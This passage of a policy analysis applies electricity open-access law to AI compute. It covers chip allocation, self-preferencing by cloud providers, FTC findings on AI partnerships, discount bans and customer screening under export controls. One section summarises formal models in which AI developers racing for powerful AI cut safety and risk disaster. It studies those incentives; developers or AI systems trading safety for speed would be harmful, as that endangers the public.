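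The exemption could also keep new suppliers out of the market, leaving startups with less compute to rent. Under the Vanderbilt bill, SpaceX's first rental contract would have made it a cloud provider, and it would have had to separate its AI business within a year. It might instead have left the spare chips idle or used them itself. Meta, whose main AI lab was using about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, would face the same choice if it considered renting some out.

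FERC partly closed a similar gap for city and federal utilities through reciprocity. For compute, reciprocity would mean that a company renting a provider's chips must offer that provider comparable access to its own chips. Google would have to offer SpaceX access, but a company that rented no chips would have no such obligation. For electricity, Congress went further in 2005 and let FERC order exempt utilities to carry power on terms comparable to those they give themselves. FERC proposed to use this authority case by case, for example when an exempt utility refused a request.

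A reserve power of that kind would suit compute better than a blanket exemption. If the power applied to any company that owned more than a set number of chips, whether or not the company rented them out, large owners would gain little by leaving the rental market. Smaller owners could start renting out chips without taking on the full set of duties.

### Three requests for 15,000 chips

Suppose a provider that must treat its customers equally owns a cluster of 100,000 chips. Customers hold 60,000 under long contracts, the provider's own researchers use 25,000, and 15,000 are spare. Three requests arrive in this order:

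- A startup wants 10,000 connected chips for three months to train a model, and would pay up to $3 per chip-hour.
- An established developer wants 12,000 connected chips for two years, and would pay $4.
- A company that answers users' questions with finished models wants 8,000 chips for a month. It would pay $2.50 and does not need the chips to be connected.

They want 30,000 chips in total, twice the number available. The table assumes that the startup and the developer would accept a partial block only if the rule forced them to.

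| Method | Startup | Established developer | Question-answering company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 10,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Pro rata | 5,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Auction | 0 | 12,000 | 3,000 |

**First come, first served** gives the startup everything it wanted, but only because it applied first. Under FERC's version, a longer request can displace one for less than a year, so the startup would have to commit to two years to keep its place. At a published price of $2 per chip-hour, that would raise its bill from $43 million to $350 million.

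**An auction** gives the chips to whoever will pay most for them. This often puts them to their most valuable use, but it also favours customers with the most money. If the provider's own researchers can bid, they could offer $10 per chip-hour and win every chip, because the provider would be paying itself.

**Pro rata division** could ruin the startup, even though it sounds the fairest. FERC uses it when an emergency forces a utility to cut firm deliveries, and half a delivery of power is still worth roughly half as much. But in a typical large training run, thousands of chips work on one model and exchange results after every step, so a slow connection delays all of them.

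With 5,000 chips, the startup can do only half of its planned training before its rental ends. If the 5,000 are also scattered around the data centre, slow connections might reduce the usable speed from 40 percent of the peak to 20 percent. The startup would finish only a quarter of the planned run and need 360 days to complete it. It would have spent half its budget on a model that may be useless to customers. If the question-answering company received fewer chips, it would just answer fewer questions.

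In a shortage, a compute rule should therefore favor pausing a training run over taking away part of its cluster. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model so that they can resume later. Suppose an emergency forces the provider to take back some chips. Pausing the startup's whole run for one week would free as much chip time as taking half its chips for two weeks. The pause would delay the run by about a week, while halving the cluster would delay it by at least a week and might stop it altogether if the model no longer fit on the remaining chips.

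### Who decides that 15,000 are available?

The example took the number of spare chips as given, but in practice the provider would calculate it. Order 888-A lets a utility hold back capacity for growth in its own customers' demand, if it can reasonably forecast the growth within its planning period. The utility must post that capacity and let others use it in the meantime.

Suppose the cloud provider forecasts that its next model will need 10,000 more chips and sets aside another 3,000 in case of breakdowns. The number of available chips falls from 15,000 to 2,000. None of the three customers gets what it asked for, although the provider has not refused anyone in particular.

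The trade group American Forest & Paper, which asked FERC to change this rule, warned that utilities would have an incentive to overestimate growth and forecast too far ahead. The problem would be worse for compute, because a regulator can check a utility's forecast against past demand and the number of homes under construction but has little evidence for checking a lab's claim about its next model.

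Slawson would require AI companies to disclose how much compute they use in training and how their models perform in tests. A regulator could then investigate an owner that turned rivals away while adding chips to a model that had stopped improving. These disclosures would catch only some hoarding. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not to the final training of its models. A regulator could learn little about those experiments from test results for finished models, and many experiments fail for honest reasons.

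Requiring the provider to release chips until it needs them would help the question-answering company. But the startup could not risk a three-month run on chips that the provider might reclaim the next week, so the provider would have to promise at least three months' notice.

A coalition of power traders suggested charging utilities the full price for the capacity they reserved and crediting the money to customers with firm service. The credit would make the charge a real expense rather than a payment within one company. Under the same rule, a cloud provider that reserved 10,000 chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour would pay about $175 million. A provider that really needed the chips might still pay that, but it would have a reason not to exaggerate its needs.

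### Would sharing stop companies from building?

Critics of utility-style rules can argue that access to existing chips matters much less than how many new ones companies install. Transmission owners accept price regulation partly because it protects them. In a simplified form, the regulator sets the yearly charge like this:

*yearly charge = operating costs + depreciation + allowed return × investment not yet recovered*

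Ignoring operating costs, a $1 billion line that lasts 40 years would earn $125 million in its first year at an allowed return of 10 percent. Of that, $25 million is depreciation. The owner can wait decades to recover the rest of its investment because its customers have few other ways to get power delivered.

A $1 billion cluster that lasts five years must earn $300 million in its first year and $260 million in its third. By then, newer chips may do the same work for half the price. Customers can leave, so the owner might have to settle for $130 million. In a shortage, customers might be willing to pay $400 million, but the regulator would hold the charge at $260 million. Because the owner would bear the losses from cheaper chips but couldn't keep the gains from shortages, it would build less.

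Companies are building compute very quickly without any such rule. Google raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to GSFM. Epoch AI found that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since GPT-4's release in 2023. If such a rule slowed the growth of the world's compute from a factor of 3 each year to 2.7, there would be 10 percent less compute after one year and 19 percent less after two. Dividing the existing chips more fairly would have to help startups a great deal to make up for that.

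The critics can add that, according to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading labs, and that the shortage may have changed a lot by the time a regulator has written a tariff and defended it in court. By contrast, the transmission lines FERC regulated did not change much while it defended its rules in court.

This is a good argument against regulating prices but a much weaker one against requiring equal treatment. A rule could let the provider charge whatever it liked, as long as its own researchers and partners faced the same price. The provider would keep its profits from renting during a shortage and lose only the ability to favour itself. A provider with no models of its own would lose almost nothing. Google might lose more, because it may build computing capacity partly to give Gemini an advantage, though nobody has measured how large a part this plays. Narechania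 and Sitaraman expect regulation to encourage innovation among companies that depend on AI infrastructure, since they would have less to fear from their suppliers, but nobody has measured that gain either.

Long contracts need separate treatment. A lender is more willing to finance a data centre if customers have already promised to rent it, so a law that reopened existing contracts would endanger construction. FERC's tariff let customers keep their existing transmission agreements until FERC modified them. Copying that approach would protect investment, but newcomers might wait years for the contracted chips. A right to resell unused capacity would shorten the wait for some newcomers.

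### Rules of conduct or separate ownership

Structural separation is easier to police than rules of conduct, because it is hard to tell whether a partner is getting a better deal than other customers. Microsoft, for example, supplied OpenAI with compute in return for money and the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products. Suppose a startup pays $2 per chip-hour, while a partner pays $1.40 and grants similar rights. The partner has a better deal only if those rights are worth less than 60 cents per chip-hour, and Slawson doubts that even the two companies could value them reliably. Slawson would limit the length of such contracts so that the parties had to revalue the rights every few years. A separately owned cloud would have fewer AI products to put the models in, so it would have more reason to ask for money instead.

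Separation also has disadvantages. Google's chip designers, data-centre engineers and AI researchers are in one company and can adapt their work to each other's needs. An integrated owner can also move chips to its own research as soon as customers stop using them at night.

These benefits are real, but they may not require joint ownership. A separate cloud company could rent out its idle chips cheaply on the condition that it could take them back, much as utilities sell non-firm transmission. OpenAI and Anthropic have built leading models while renting nearly all their hardware, which is good evidence that a developer can succeed without owning a cloud. However, both companies have had unusually close relationships with their suppliers, which a strict access rule might forbid.

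Ramzanali argues in *Issues in Science and Technology* that requiring Amazon, Microsoft and Google to sell their cloud businesses would be the most efficient solution. It may be the most efficient option for enforcement, but a forced sale is hard to reverse, and the evidence that cloud providers favour themselves is still limited. FERC made a similar judgement in 2006, when it kept functional unbundling and described corporate separation as "more intrusive and costly".

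The electricity regulator kept its conduct rules, the lighter remedy, even after years of doubts about whether they worked. A compute law that began with conduct rules should therefore state in advance which findings would lead to separation. Repeated queue-jumping by a provider's own researchers would be one sensible trigger.

### An independent operator for pooled compute

An independent compute operator could work like the regional grid operators that Order 2000 encouraged. Amazon, Microsoft and other providers would keep their data centres and earn the rent, while the operator took requests, assigned chips and published how much capacity was spare. The providers' own researchers would have to apply to the operator like everyone else.

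This would deal with self-preferencing more directly than conduct rules, without forcing anyone to sell a business. However, much of the benefit of a grid operator comes from the way power flows across a whole region's lines, whereas a training run in a Texas data centre does not slow down one in Virginia.

Pooling also cannot create the large clusters that developers most need. Five thousand spare chips at Amazon and five thousand at Google do not make one cluster of 10,000, because they are in different places and may be different types. A pool would work better for jobs that can be split into small pieces, such as answering users' questions.

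A shared operator could also spread technical failures. In October 2025, human errors caused separate outages at Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, disrupting services from messaging apps to airline websites. If one body's software assigned chips at every large provider, a similar mistake could affect them all at once.

A more limited body would avoid most of these problems. It would run the queue for large clusters at each provider, check the provider's forecasts and publish the number of spare chips, but the provider would still operate the machines. Entergy's outside coordinator of transmission service is a partial precedent. In the example, such a body could have questioned the provider's reserve of 13,000 chips before the startup lost its chance to train.

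## Would open access reduce concentration among AI developers?

An access rule could get a startup 10,000 chips and still leave the same few companies building the leading models. Whether the rule reduces concentration depends on what keeps other companies out, and the obstacles differ between renting out compute, building frontier models and building products on top of them.

### Three markets with different obstacles

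A new company that wants to rent out compute needs chips, electricity and customers, and a rule that opens Amazon's data centres would not provide any of them. Contracts could still shut the company out, because the largest developers may already have committed their spending to other providers, a possibility that FTC staff raised. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay its three main clouds at least $276 billion even if it leaves the capacity idle. About $121 billion of that goes to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. But Anthropic also agreed between May and October 2026 to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). SpaceX had only just entered the market, and it won a contract about as large as Google's without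 any access rule.

Developers of frontier models face more obstacles. Slawson points out that a developer must pay for training before it sells anything, that its average costs fall as sales grow, and that a popular model attracts more customers and outside programmers. Skilled staff are also scarce. One company told the FTC that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model.

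Access terms are also an obstacle, at least during shortages. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups, which needed chips in short bursts and could not commit to long contracts. The obstacle for these startups was the length of the contract rather than its price. Equal terms would not help them if those terms favoured long commitments, as FERC's priority rules do.

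Slawson also mentions that entry gets easier as each increase in scale improves models less and as compute gets cheaper. Leading developers have nevertheless kept increasing their spending, so they apparently still expect more scale to be worth the money.

A company that builds products, such as a legal assistant, usually rents access to a finished model and may never rent a chip. It depends on model developers and on marketplaces such as Amazon's Bedrock, where a cloud provider sells other companies' models alongside its own. At least one provider tracked how often customers used its own models compared with rivals' and based business decisions on the results. FTC staff left open whether providers steer customers towards their own models. A rule about chips would not stop such steering, and it would help product companies only if it led more developers to offer good models.

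### What the FTC found about favouritism

The best evidence on favouritism is still the FTC staff study of the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships, which uses company documents from before October 2024.

The study's evidence on discounts is suggestive but incomplete. Google publicly offered about 56 percent off some AI chips to customers who committed for three years, while an industry guide suggested that 6 percent was reasonable for a customer who promised Amazon $1 million a year. Some partners' larger discounts may reflect their promises to spend billions, since a provider might give any customer that size a similar deal. The clearest sign of harm to others comes from an employee of one provider, who complained that "a few large customers who are getting steep discounts" were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and that this was encouraging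 hoarding.

Exclusive deals have bound both cloud providers and AI developers. Microsoft built a supercomputer only for OpenAI, which could use only Microsoft's cloud. At least one partnership effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. An access rule that binds only providers would leave developers' promises in place, so lawmakers would have to ban those separately. Even then, developers would need time to switch clouds. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later.

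The findings on sensitive information are the most worrying for a developer that competes with its supplier. At least one provider could see its partner's customer counts, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. One provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for AI's infrastructure needs. Another company mentioned the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. Equal prices would not stop providers from seeing or using this information. Open access rules for compute would need something like Order 889's separation of staff, extended to cover information about customers.

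Two of the five FTC commissioners objected to part of the study. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing the staff's account of the partnerships but not their discussion of possible effects. He told readers to skip that discussion or read it "with tremendous skepticism", arguing that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. This is a fair objection to predictions about competition, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about what the contracts contained.

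### The partnerships since 2024

OpenAI's exclusive arrangement with Microsoft has mostly ended. In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new capacity in return for a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). That October, OpenAI gained the right to sell some products on other clouds, and Microsoft became free to pursue human-level AI without OpenAI. Under changes made in April 2026, OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, although they normally appear on Microsoft's first. Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032; the licence was previously exclusive.

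The financial ties have nevertheless grown. Microsoft received $24.1 billion from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026) in the *Foreign Policy Journal*. It then received about $10 billion in one quarter, nearly 11 percent of its revenue (24matins, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*, 2026).

Anthropic has spread its spending across more suppliers while making longer commitments to each. In April 2026 Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, and Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic, with the option to invest up to $20 billion more. Microsoft, which was not part of the FTC's study of Anthropic, is now both an investor and a supplier.

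In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that these suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs" and gain information that could "inform their competitive strategies". Companies list possible risks in such documents, so this is not evidence that either has happened. However, Anthropic is paying to reduce the risk. Forlini reports that it has begun leasing data centres from other partners, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years.

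No access rule required these changes. OpenAI and Anthropic could negotiate them because they are among the world's largest buyers of compute. A developer that spends $20 million a year lacks that bargaining power, and it is the kind of customer an access rule would protect.

### What equal prices could save

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run. Slawson cites an estimate of about $100 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the growth in costs continued.

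Suppose a new developer pays $2 per chip-hour and a cloud provider's partner pays $1.40. At the partner's price, a training run that would have cost the newcomer $1 billion would cost $700 million. That $300 million saving is more than most startups ever raise, but a frontier developer also has to pay for failed experiments, staff and enough chips to answer customers' questions. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13.07 billion, and close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, according to figures relayed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026.

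The amount of compute a developer can use depends on its budget as well as the price it pays:

*compute gap = (rival's budget ÷ own budget) × (own price ÷ rival's price)*

The table applies this to two developers that pay $2 while their main rival pays $1.40. The large rival's budget is a little below Anthropic's recent yearly rate.

| | Own yearly compute budget | Rival's budget | Rival's advantage now | Rival's advantage at equal prices |
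|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized developer | $200 million | $200 million | 1.4 times | None |
| New frontier developer | $1 billion | $20 billion | 29 times | 20 times |

Equal prices eliminate the mid-sized developer's disadvantage. The new frontier developer saves five times as much as the mid-sized one but still has only one-twentieth of its rival's compute. To catch up through price alone, it would have to pay 7 cents per chip-hour.

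The example favors the newcomer, because a provider required to charge everyone the same price would probably set it above $1.40. It also assumes chips are available. In a shortage, a guaranteed place in the queue might help a frontier entrant more than any discount, but the entrant would still need investors willing to finance years of losses. An access rule is therefore more likely to produce additional mid-sized developers than another developer the size of OpenAI.

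### Who would lose from a ban on discounts and credits

The Vanderbilt bill would go further than equal treatment by banning volume discounts and cloud credits. In Issues in Science and Technology, Ramzanali describes discounts for committed spending as a common practice that harms competition. The FTC, in its summary of the staff study, listed the effects of credits and committed spending among the questions that still needed research.

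Suppose large customers with long commitments use 60 percent of a provider's chip-hours and get the 56 percent discount that Google advertised, so they pay $0.88. Everyone else pays $2. If the provider had to charge one price and wanted the same revenue from the same sales, that price would be about $1.33:

- The large customers would pay 51 percent more.
- A mid-sized developer on the list price would pay 34 percent less.
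- A startup whose credits cover half its bill now pays $1 in cash, so it would pay 33 percent more.
- A startup living entirely on credits would go from paying nothing to paying $1.33.

A startup gains from the ban only if the price of compute falls by a larger percentage than the share of its compute bill that credits cover. The youngest companies, which may have a few months of free compute and almost no revenue, would be hurt the most. But a startup that builds everything on one provider's free chips may later find it expensive to leave.

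The bill would also hurt new cloud providers, because it would stop every provider from using free trials and introductory offers, which are an obvious way to win customers from Amazon.

The effect on large customers is harder to judge, because they take on risk in return for the discount. Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's commitments could squeeze its margins if its own customers, who can leave at any time, buy less than it expects. The discount compensates Anthropic for that risk. Under a ban, the provider would have to bear the risk itself and might build fewer data centres.

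Lawmakers could instead borrow FERC's rule for ancillary services by requiring providers to post each discount and offer it to any customer that accepts the same commitment. A startup that can't promise three years of spending would still pay more than customers that can, but it would no longer pay more than a provider's partner that makes the same commitment. Small credits with no exclusivity conditions could remain legal.

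### More developers and the risk of a race

Some people who worry about dangerous AI would prefer fewer frontier developers. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the best-known formal version of this concern in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013.

In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, there is a 20 percent chance of disaster. A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

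When the teams know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* minus the margin. That gamble is worth about *s* minus the margin, while accepting defeat is worth *s* × (1 − enmity). The leader must therefore keep its safety low enough that overtaking isn't worthwhile:

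*winner's safety = leader's margin ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1*

With more teams, the two best are likely to be closer together, so the margin shrinks. If capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the average chance of disaster is:

| Number of teams | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 82% | 91% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. For two teams with an enmity of 1, halving the range of capabilities raises the risk from 67 to 83 percent, the same as adding three more teams. Equal access to compute could therefore increase racing without any new entrant if it helped the second-best developer catch up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that knowing more about rivals' capabilities increases the danger, which is a reason for caution about publishing who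 has booked which chips.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a related model in which developers buy compute and divide their effort between performance and safety. When the developers are alike, more expensive compute improves safety only if performance scales faster than safety. If safety scales faster, cheaper compute is better for safety. They also find that subsidising the more productive developer is often safer than giving the same money to others, which counts against replacing a leader's private discount with equal prices. But helping a developer that is only slightly more careful than its competitors often makes things worse. Cloud providers choose partners for commercial reasons, so the developer they favour may not be the safest.

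Both models leave out things that could change the answer. In the racing model there is one winner, and caution brings no commercial benefit. Real developers keep competing after each release, and they sell to hospitals and banks, which may refuse a product they consider unsafe. The models are more useful for identifying which factors matter, such as the gap between the leaders, than for deciding how many developers there should be.

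A simpler reason to prefer few developers is that an agreed slowdown would be easier to maintain. If each company has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all of them do is 73 percent with three companies and 43 percent with eight. One company breaking the agreement may be enough to make the others abandon it. More companies also require more inspections. Equal prices would help mid-sized developers most, and these developers add little to either problem as long as they stay well behind the frontier.

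### The dangers of relying on a few

A regulator that oversees three companies may come to depend on them, because they employ most of the people who understand the technology and supply most of the information the regulator uses. The regulator may also hesitate to suspend one of them if hospitals, banks and government departments all run on its models. With ten capable developers, the regulator could compare their safety practices and suspend one while its customers moved to another.

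Three companies can reach an agreement more easily than a larger group can, but they can also more easily write it in their own interest. They might accept a slowdown whose main effect is to stop anyone else from catching up. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, the few people who run these companies could also gain political and economic influence that no election or competitor would limit. The racing models leave this danger out because a safe victory by one team is at least an acceptable outcome in them.

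Having few developers also means having few independent models. If thousands of companies build on one model, a flaw in it may affect them all at once. New developers would not prevent cloud outages like those of October 2025, because most would rent from the same three clouds. Anthropic sells Claude on all three, which protects its customers if one cloud fails but not if Claude itself has a fault.

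Structural separation would affect these dangers differently than equal prices would. If Google had to sell its cloud business, its AI lab would rent chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. No single company would then control both a frontier model and the compute its rivals need, and the number of developers in the race would stay the same.

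## Can a provider that must serve all comers still screen its customers?

A duty to serve and a know-your-customer (KYC) duty can coexist if the law specifies in advance which facts justify a refusal. The two duties conflict when the provider has to use its own judgement, especially if it competes with the customer.

### How customer checks would work

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes a detailed scheme for screening customers. It would apply mainly to cloud providers with enough advanced chips for a frontier training run, though Egan and Heim think it could also cover companies that train on their own chips. Only customers at or above a training compute threshold would face full checks. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used for models such as GPT-4, which in 2023 would have covered only a handful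 of developers. The government would review the threshold regularly.

A check would go roughly like this:

1. The customer places an order. An order this large costs tens of millions of dollars and usually involves the sales team, so the provider knows about it in advance.
2. The customer supplies its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It also gives the name, birth date, nationality, home address and identity number of its key staff and every "beneficial owner", meaning anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company or has substantial control over it.
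3. The provider checks these details against government registries and sanctions lists.
4. The customer describes in general terms what it wants the compute for. If it plans to rent the compute to others, the provider may look into them too.
5. During the rental, the provider watches for changes, such as a customer that ordered chips to run a finished model but seems to be training a new one.
6. The provider reports customers that match a "high-risk" profile to the government.
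7. It keeps records of whom it served and whom it refused.

Customers can also reach the threshold gradually. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and cutting off any who reach it without completing the check. If the threshold were 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to common estimates for GPT-4, the startup that rents 10,000 chips would get its warnings on days 29 and 47 and reach the threshold on day 58, after spending about $28 million. These dates assume that its chips run at 40 percent of peak speed. The provider bills by the chip-hour and may not know the true figure. If it counted every chip at full speed, it would calculate that the startup reached the threshold on day 24. Checking the customer before the run starts avoids this problem.

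Some of the high-risk factors are simple to apply, such as whether a customer is on the US Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Others require judgement, including "strong links" to a country of concern, which might mean a director's affiliation with a research institute there, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. An honest startup could meet both of these criteria. Egan and Heim would have the provider report such customers but not necessarily refuse them, though a customer that could not explain its funding might lose access.

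Customers may try to evade the checks. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their money into smaller amounts. A developer could similarly divide a project between several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to catch this, but they note that antitrust law may restrict sharing between competitors. Sharing would also create a problem for access, because a startup wrongly suspected by one provider could then be suspected by all the others.

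### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls within the Commerce Department, proposed a narrower identity check for far more accounts. Its proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), carried out two presidential orders. President Trump's January 2021 order responded to foreign hackers who rent American servers and move on before investigators can trace them. President Biden's October 2023 order added reports on foreign customers who train large models.

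The rule would have applied to all American providers of cloud infrastructure, but only to their foreign customers. Providers would also have had to make foreign resellers check their own customers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and tried to identify beneficial owners. After an investigation, the Commerce Secretary could have restricted accounts for a particular foreign person, or for customers from a country where many people misused American clouds.

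A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking, so American customers would probably have had to answer some questions too. At the time, providers normally required little more than an email address and a payment method.

BIS had received 21 comments on an early outline in 2021, and most commenters worried about the cost. Some expected skilled hackers to get past any identity check, and others warned that foreign customers would move to non-American clouds. The point about hackers holds for small accounts, since a hacker may need only a few servers for a day. It is weaker for frontier training, because a developer that needs thousands of chips for months is harder to disguise.

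Allison and Triolo also objected that providers would have to take customers' word for sensitive details such as past security breaches. They added that both presidential orders relied heavily on a 1970s emergency powers law, and that opponents might challenge that use in court. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the plan threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance".

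BIS had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on model training. Trump's 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks, remained in force. His administration later suggested that it supported such checks, but the rule was still unfinished when Ramzanali published his model bill in September 2025, and BIS appears not to have finished it since. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). The bill would add little if providers already had a general duty to report such misuse.

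### Controls on the remote use of chips

BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power did not count as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. So a Chinese company could rent chips that American companies were not allowed to sell it.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would let BIS control remote access in the same way as exports. Meanwhile, BIS has used its control over chip exports to require screening. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), it reviews case by case applications to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Among other conditions, the buyer must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised users out, and the exporter must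 list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that it wanted to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip sales. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports on one suspected case, involving the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed.

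According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running for a year at 40 percent of peak speed, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations, a third of the startup's planned run.

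The licence requirement applies to chips that a company exports or transfers abroad, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap.

If the law forbids a provider from serving someone, an access rule can simply recognise the ban. Doubtful cases are harder because "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a data centre that is unsure who owns a customer may find it safest to refuse. An access regulator would have to decide how much evidence justifies a refusal.

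### Refusals that access law already allows

FERC's tariff lists in advance the grounds on which a utility can refuse a customer, such as a failed credit check or missing technical data, and a regulator can later check whether those grounds applied. A requirement that customers name every beneficial owner can also be set in advance and checked later. The existing oath that a customer is not a front for a transmission line owner is already a simple ownership check.

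Danger is a more difficult ground for refusing service. Railways, which also have a duty to serve, have tried to avoid carrying chlorine because a leak can kill people. In 2009 Union Pacific objected to hauling it from a plant in Utah to Texas and Louisiana, where buyers had closer suppliers. The federal railway regulator ruled that Union Pacific had to quote a price, because the government had already set safety rules for such shipments and the railway could not replace them with its own view of the risk.

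Under the same approach for compute, a public body would decide which customers are too dangerous to serve, and providers would apply its decisions. But few rules for training AI models are as detailed as those for carrying chlorine. Until there are more, providers will have to use some judgement of their own, and an access rule has to allow for that.

### Banks have both problems at once

American banks must identify their customers, find out who owns them, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim write that regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules until 1985, when Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty and reporting rose sharply. By 2022, US financial companies were spending an estimated $40.7 billion a year to prevent financial crime.

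Banks can also reduce their risk of a penalty by dropping customers. The US Treasury reported in 2023 that some banks had cut off whole categories, such as money-transfer companies and charities working in war zones, and that profitability was the main reason. An account that earns a few hundred dollars a year does not justify an expensive review.

Providers are less likely to refuse large compute customers because of screening costs. A $100,000 review would add only about 0.2 percent to the startup's $43 million bill. But the 2024 proposal would also have required an identity check for a foreign student renting one chip, and the provider might have found it cheaper to refuse such a small account.

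The American dispute over "fair access" to banking is about why banks refuse customers. Gun sellers, oil companies, cryptocurrency firms and conservative groups have complained that banks rejected them for political reasons. In January 2021 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, finalized a rule that would have let the largest banks refuse customers only under measurable, impartial standards set in advance. The OCC paused the rule after the change of administration, and it never took effect.

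President Trump revived the idea in an executive order in August 2025. The order directed regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason to criticise banks, and to find and penalise banks that had refused customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. Under the order, refusals should rest on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". That October the OCC and another bank regulator proposed a rule to bar their examiners from pressing banks over reputation risk. In December the OCC reported that, between 2020 and 2023, the nine largest national banks had all restricted services to some lawful industries or required extra approval to serve them.

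The order left the duty to check customers in place. It also did not give anyone a general right to an account, so it is closer to a ban on certain reasons for refusal than to a duty to serve.

Banks replied that regulators and money-laundering rules had pushed them into many of these refusals. Outsiders can't easily test this claim, because federal law forbids banks to tell customers that they have been reported as suspicious. A bank may send the same vague letter to a company it suspects of fraud and to one whose politics it dislikes. If compute providers' reports to the government were equally secret, a provider could cite "security concerns" as a cover for refusing a competitor.

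A 2014 EU directive imposes both a duty to serve and a duty to screen. It gives people who live legally in the EU a right to a basic bank account, but a bank must refuse to open one if doing so would break money-laundering rules. The bank must give the specific reason in writing, unless disclosure would endanger security or an investigation, and tell the applicant where to complain. The directive covers only consumers, whose identities are much easier to check than the ownership of a company.

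### Screening under the Vanderbilt bill

Ramzanali's blueprint combines a neutrality rule with a KYC rule. When discussing neutrality, he proposes protecting "similarly situated customers seeking lawful and reasonable use" of the cloud. The bill bans discrimination among "similarly situated users" but omits the words about lawful and reasonable use.

The bill's rules of construction restore only part of what is missing, by providing that nothing in the bill limits the application of any other law. A provider could therefore still refuse a customer if sanctions, export controls or a finalized KYC rule required it. However, the KYC section covers only foreign customers. If a provider turned away an American company for refusing to identify its owners, and no other law required the company to identify them, the provider would have to convince a court that the company was not "similarly situated"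 to customers who had identified theirs. The provider would probably have a good argument, but if it lost, it could owe three times the company's damages, and the bill does not protect refusals made in good faith.

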